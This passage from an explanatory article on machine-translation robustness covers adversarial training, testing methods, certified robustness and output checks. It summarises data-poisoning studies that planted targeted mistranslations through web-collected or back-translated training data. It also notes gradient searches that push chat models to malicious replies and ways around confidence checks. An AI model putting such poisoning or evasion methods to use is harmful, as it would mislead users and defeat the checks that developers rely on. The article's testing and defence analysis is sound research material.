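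| Training text | Clean test | Edits chosen by gradient | Similar edits chosen at random | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 31.81 | 5.50 | 6.78 | 4.20 |
| Random edits | 28.27 | 10.79 | 27.35 | 6.29 |
| Gradient edits and clean text | 31.81 | 26.51 | 27.38 | 7.75 |
| Gradient edits, scrambled words, human misspellings and clean text | 31.54 | 25.06 | 26.38 | 28.95 |

Training on gradient edits raised the score under such edits from 5.50 to 26.51 without lowering the score on clean German text. It lowered the clean scores for French and Czech by 0.4 and 0.9 points. It also protected against random edits, but training on random edits gave little protection against gradient edits.

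However, the same model scored only 7.75 on scrambled words. It had learned to handle one edit per word, and scrambling can move every letter. Adding scrambled words to the training text solved this, but only because the researchers had thought of it. An attacker can look for a kind of damage that the developer left out of the training text.

The tests also leave out targeted flips. After training the models, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked them with the same quick method they had used in training, and aimed only to ruin the translation. They didn't repeat their attacks on single words, so the score of 26.51 doesn't show whether a misspelled "Psychotherapeut" could still be translated as "psychopath".

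Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, trained Transformers on sentences with whole words replaced. For each word to be replaced, they took the ten words that a language model ranked most likely to fit there and used the gradient to pick the most damaging one. They also replaced words in the partial translations that the decoder reads during training, so that the decoder would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

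The special training raised BLEU on ordinary translation from 28.40 to 30.01 for English to German, and by up to 2.8 points for Chinese to English. The researchers then replaced 15% of the words in Chinese test sentences with similar words. The ordinary model scored 35.71 and the specially trained one 39.89, a lead of 4.2 points. The specially trained model already led by 2.4 points on clean text, so the gain in robustness was smaller than 4.2 points. The researchers also chose the replacements without using the new model's gradients, so the result is better evidence about accidental changes than about an attacker.

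Two recent papers also tested random damage rather than targeted changes. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) reports that corrupting half of the training verses gave the best balance between quality and robustness to noise. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (2025) reports that teaching a language model to follow translation instructions made it better at handling swapped, doubled and missing letters, even though this was not adversarial training.

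*Where to Defend?* (2026) covers gradient attacks, but on a network that encodes text for transmission over a noisy channel. Adversarial training restored that network's robustness, though one version of the training sometimes did worse under stronger attacks. The paper links this to the training and test attacks measuring the size of a change differently, which suggests that even a technical difference between the two can weaken the protection.

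### Counting the edits

A tester might hope to try every small edit. Take a sentence of 60 characters and the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard. Each character has 94 possible replacements, so the number of ways to replace k characters is

N(k) = C(60, k) × 94^k

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 60. The last column assumes a system that translates 100 sentences a second:

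| Characters replaced | Possible sentences | Time to translate them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,640 | 56 seconds |
| 2 | 15.6 million | 43 hours |
| 3 | 28.4 billion | 9 years |

This is for a single sentence, and it leaves out insertions, deletions and all the characters that aren't on the keyboard.

Testers can try only a sample of the possible edits. Suppose a tester tries 10,000 random edits and finds no failures. If a share p of all edits caused failures, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for random edits is below about 0.03%.

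A failure rate of at most 0.03% is reassuring for someone who makes an occasional typing error. But 0.03% of the two-character edits is about 4,700 sentences, and 0.03% of the three-character edits is about 8.5 million. The test can't rule out that many failures, and an attacker needs only one. A million random tests without a failure would lower the limit to 0.0003%, which still allows about 85,000 harmful three-character edits.

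A gradient-based search for failures is a much tougher test, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. He and Glass's search on chat models missed many inputs that certainly existed. They could check every possible input only in a small artificial task, where none produced a malicious reply.

### Comparing related translations

Even a tester with unlimited computing power would need to know which translations are wrong. Human translations to compare against are expensive, and developers have already used many of the existing ones for training. Automated tests avoid the need for them by translating related sentences and looking for differences that shouldn't be there.

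*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) relies on the idea that changing one word shouldn't change the grammar of the translation. Google correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and did the same with "cute people", but with "tall people" the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall". Their program uses a language model to replace one noun or adjective at a time, analyses the grammar of each translation, and reports the sentences whose translations differ most in structure.

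"Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation" tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator with a program that changes one word in a sentence and compares the structure of the translations. On 200 sentences from CNN, the program reported 92 suspicious cases for Google, of which 64 contained a real error, and 100 for Bing, of which 70 did. Many of the errors appeared only after the program had changed a word, so a test on the original sentences would have missed them.

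The next year, the same three researchers compared the translation of a noun phrase by itself with its translation inside a longer text, assuming the two should be much the same (He, Meister and Su, 2020, *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency*). Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly, but its Chinese for "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant that Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie. To find such errors, their program counts how many Chinese characters from the short translation are missing from the long one.

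On the same 200 sentences, this found 123 wrong translations by Google and 142 by Bing. About 79% of the reported pairs for Google and 78% for Bing contained a real error. Most of the false alarms arose because a phrase had more than one correct translation. For example, Chinese has two suitable words for "parts" in "other parts of the world". The tester can avoid many false alarms by tolerating a few missing characters, but then also misses many errors. Adding up the results for both services gives:

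| Missing characters tolerated | Pairs reported | Pairs with a real error | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 331 | 79% |
| 2 | 122 | 115 | 94% |
| 5 | 13 | 13 | 100% |

The researchers also ran the 2019 program and a rival, TransRepair, on these sentences. The new program found 207 wrong translations that the other two missed, the 2019 program found 155 that the others missed, and TransRepair found 88. All three programs found the same wrong translations in only seven cases per service. With so little overlap, there were probably many errors that none of them found.

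The 2019 program would detect targeted flips poorly because it compares only the grammar, which usually stays the same when "sad" is replaced with "happy". TransRepair seems better suited to the temperature example, because the errors that only it found came mainly from changing one number, such as "five" to "six". If it compared the translations for 100°F and 102°F, it might detect that the second had a different unit. But it would have to try that pair, and none of these programs uses gradients to search for the worst pair. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) lists several later methods, including one that compares logical relations and quantifiers, which might catch some reversals of meaning. None of the three programs is designed to detect malicious nonsense, since they start from well-formed sentences.

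Translation errors are easier to fix than to find. He et al. tested a Transformer of their own, corrected 42 of its wrong translations by hand and briefly trained it on the corrections. The model then translated 40 of the 42 texts correctly, and its general BLEU score barely changed. They checked the repair on the same 42 texts, so the result doesn't show whether similar errors elsewhere had disappeared.

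Tests that look for odd reactions to edits may also miss errors that someone has planted in the training data. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, trained a German-to-English system that translated "help refugees" as "stop refugees" but handled "help" and "refugees" correctly in other phrases. In a system with 29.6 million training pairs, 2,048 planted pairs were enough to turn "immigrants" into "illegal immigrants" in 53% of test sentences, and 4,096 pairs did so in 87%, while BLEU scores hardly changed. An attacker could plant such pairs on bilingual websites, since a standard program for collecting translations accepted up to 48% of them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, achieved similar effects by planting only English text, which developers often machine-translate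 into the source language to create extra training pairs. The planted sentences needed to make up only 0.02% of the training set. The wrong translation appears on normal input, so a tester has to try the right phrase and know what it means. Further training on clean data may help, and in one of Xu and colleagues' experiments it cut the attack's average success rate to 3% or less.

### What a proof can cover

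Certified robustness would avoid the problem of sampling. It is a mathematical guarantee that no edit within a stated limit changes the output in a stated way. Researchers have proved such guarantees for text classifiers, which choose one label from a short list.

One method uses interval bounds. Suppose a film review calls the acting "good", and the attacker may replace this with "fine" or "nice". The embeddings, with invented numbers, are (0.6, 0.2) for "good", (0.5, 0.3) for "fine" and (0.8, 0.4) for "nice". The first number is therefore always between 0.5 and 0.8, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. If the classifier's score is

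2 × first number − second number − 0.3

it can't fall below 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3. If a score above zero means a favourable review, none of the three words can change the verdict. In a real network, the program works out such a range for every layer in turn.

The bound is pessimistic because no actual word has both the lowest first number and the highest second number. The lowest real score is 0.4, for "fine". In a deep network, such gaps between the bound and the real scores can add up until the final range includes both verdicts and cannot rule out either one.

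In 2019, Jia and colleagues applied interval bounds to synonym substitutions, and Huang and colleagues applied them to substitutions between letters close together on the keyboard. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain why the substitutions had to be so restricted. If any character can replace any other, the ranges for the embeddings cover every possible sentence of that length, so the usual method can't prove anything. Interval bounds also require a fixed length, which excludes insertions and deletions.

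He and Glass searched for inputs that would make a technical support model produce malicious replies. The model produced 7.2% of them when the search could use any numbers as embeddings, but none when it was limited to real words. A proof that covered every possible embedding, including those that match no real word, would fail because of inputs that nobody could type.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues took another route. They calculated the most that inserting, deleting or replacing one character could change a classifier's score. If the correct label leads by m and one edit can reduce this lead by at most G, the number of edits that the classifier can provably withstand is at least

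⌊m / G⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With a lead of 2.5 and a maximum change of 1 per edit, the label is safe against two edits. On a standard task of sorting news stories by topic, the classifier was correct and provably safe against any one-character edit for 38.8% of stories. For two edits, the figure was 13.9%. The proof failed for most stories even though this was a simple type of network with only a few labels.

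Randomised smoothing can protect larger models. A program makes many copies of a text, deletes tokens from each at random, and has the classifier vote on the copies. *RS-Del* (2023) gives a lower limit for the winning label's share of the vote after r edits:

μ − 1 + p^r

Here μ is the winning label's share of the votes before the edits, and p is the probability of deleting each token. Suppose the program deletes 90% of the tokens and "sport" gets 95% of the votes. If an attacker replaces five tokens, the program deletes all five in 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of the copies, and what is left could equally have come from the original text. "Sport" therefore keeps at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.59 = 54% of the votes and still wins. With six edits the limit falls to 48%, too low to guarantee a majority. The program estimates μ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

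*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text, since a long text can usually lose more words and still be recognisable. With this change, a typical guarantee covers up to 10^30 times as many edited texts. But this method, too, is for classifiers.

A classifier can often recognise a story about sport from a tenth of its words, but a translator can't translate a sentence from so few, so smoothing that removes most of the words would make its translations useless. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a gentler method for language models that replaces some words with similar ones, but it still certifies a class label rather than a translation.

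Voting is also difficult when the output is a sentence. A thousand altered copies could produce hundreds of different German translations, many of them correct but none with a majority. A program could try to certify each word separately, but if each word in a 20-word translation had an independent 95% chance of being certified, the whole sentence would have a 36% chance.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by certifying a label for the output, such as harmful or harmless. For a translator, this might mean a guarantee that no one-letter edit changes a harmless translation into a threat. But "I will bill you" is one letter away from "I will kill you", and a translator that gave both a harmless translation would get the second one wrong.

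A system guaranteed to keep its translation the same after small edits would also keep it the same when those edits changed the meaning. If someone proved that no one-character edit could change a system's German translation, that would also prove that the system translated 100°F and 102°F the same way. Users want a guarantee that the translation changes exactly when the meaning does. To prove this, someone would first have to define a correct translation mathematically for every sentence that people might enter.

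Much narrower guarantees are possible. For example, a service that deletes a particular invisible character before translation can guarantee that adding it has no effect, because the model receives the same text either way.

### Ignoring noise and noticing meaning

The conflict between ignoring small changes and noticing important ones also arises in image classification. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) showed that classifiers trained to ignore small changes to handwritten digits could also ignore changes that made people see a different digit. The training used one fixed limit for all images, but the amount of change a classifier should ignore depends on the image.

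The number of edited letters is an even cruder measure of meaning. "Greu" is one letter away from "grey" and probably means the same thing, but "now" is also one letter away from "not", which means something different. A limit of one edited letter would therefore allow "now" to become "not" while excluding ordinary typos like "tomorow mornign".

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey's method has this problem with whole words. It replaces words in the source sentence but keeps the original translation as the correct answer. A language model picks replacements that fit the sentence, and opposites often fit. Changing "The soup is cold today" to "The soup is hot today" while keeping "kalt" (German for "cold") in the translation would train the translation model to confuse hot and cold. The paper's opening example of a small change replaces the Chinese word for "he" with the word for "she", which should change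 the English translation.

Their results suggest that the amount of replacement matters. When they attacked only the source sentences and replaced 25% of the words, BLEU rose from 44.59 to 45.23. When they replaced 50%, it fell to 44.25. The higher score doesn't prove that 25% is safe, because a few reversed words barely change BLEU.

Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided some of this problem by not allowing misspellings that form another known word. But learning to read misspelled words could make malicious nonsense such as "tobobombier" easier to produce, and neither team tested whether it does.

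A good human translator can read past typing errors and still notice the difference between 100 and 102, so the two abilities are compatible. A developer could train a model to keep the translation the same when a word is misspelled and to change it when a number changes. A program can easily generate training examples for numbers. For most other words, someone has to decide how each edit affects the meaning, and even two careful readers may disagree about badly garbled words.

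### Checking the output

A translation service can also leave the model unchanged and check its output for signs of failure. The following table gives the likely result of four checks on well-known examples, judged from how the checks work rather than from tests.

| Example | Number check | Translating back | Abuse filter | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102°F becomes 22°C | Catches it if it can convert units | Probably catches it | Misses it | Unclear |
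| "Grey" becomes "happy" | Misses it | Catches it if the comparison recognises opposites | Misses it | Catches it if the two words were nearly tied |
| "Tobobombier" becomes a bomb threat | Misses it | Probably catches it, along with other badly spelled text | Catches it if it covers threats, along with real threats | Unclear |
| "Good morning" becomes "attack them" | Misses it | Probably catches it | Catches it if it covers threats | Unclear |

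The number check is the most dependable of the four because there is a right answer. A program can calculate that 102°F is about 39°C and reject 22°C. It also has to allow for differences in format: 7.415 million can become 741.5万 in Chinese, and a German comma may be an English decimal point. The check can't catch errors that don't involve numbers.

Translating the output back into the source language covers more kinds of error. If the German contains "froh", the back-translation will probably contain "happy" or "glad", which a program can compare with the original "grey". But a simple count of matching words would show only a small difference, much like a change from "sad" to "unhappy". The program needs to compare meanings, which requires another language model that can make mistakes.

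The return translation can also hide an error by leaving it out. In their study of planted text, Wang and colleagues inserted the word "reprobate" before Albert Einstein's name in an English sentence and had two commercial systems translate it into German, French and Chinese. Only one of the six translations contained anything corresponding to the insult. So if a German-to-English translator added "reprobate" to a sentence about Einstein, translating the English back into German could fail to reveal the error. This was a single sentence chosen as an example, so it doesn't show how often such a check would fail.

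A confidence score, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to its words, might expose a flip in which the wrong word was only slightly more probable than the right one. But close probabilities are also common in good translations, where two words, such as "kalt" and "kühl", may both be suitable. An attacker with access to the gradients can also get around the check. The search for a flip works by making the wrong word more likely, so the attacker can continue the search after the word has changed, until the model is confident. Models can also be confidently wrong without such a search. The Qwen model, for example, was more confident about an idiom when its prompt contained a false meaning.

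An abuse filter that recognises threats can't simply block them. Someone who receives the message "I will kill you" in a language they don't read urgently needs an accurate translation, as do the police officer who investigates it and the court that hears the case. Removing the threat would leave them worse off than using a translator with no filter.

The filter therefore has to compare the translation with the source and flag only threats that the source doesn't contain. Some methods for reducing added toxicity already make this kind of comparison with lists of offensive words. The comparison would probably work for "good morning", which contains nothing threatening. It is much harder for "tobobombier the Laaand". If the filter can interpret misspelled words as well as the translator does, it will find a threat in both texts and let the translation pass. If it can't, it will also flag accurate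 translations of real threats that contain spelling mistakes.

Any of these checks would also have to be extremely accurate, because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose one translation in a million results from an attack, and a check catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of normal translations. In every million translations, it would flag about 10,000, of which fewer than one on average would be an attack. A service could hardly withhold all 10,000. It could instead mark the doubtful word and show the original beside it. That would be enough for the temperature example, since a German reader doesn't need to know English to see that 102°F has become 22°C.
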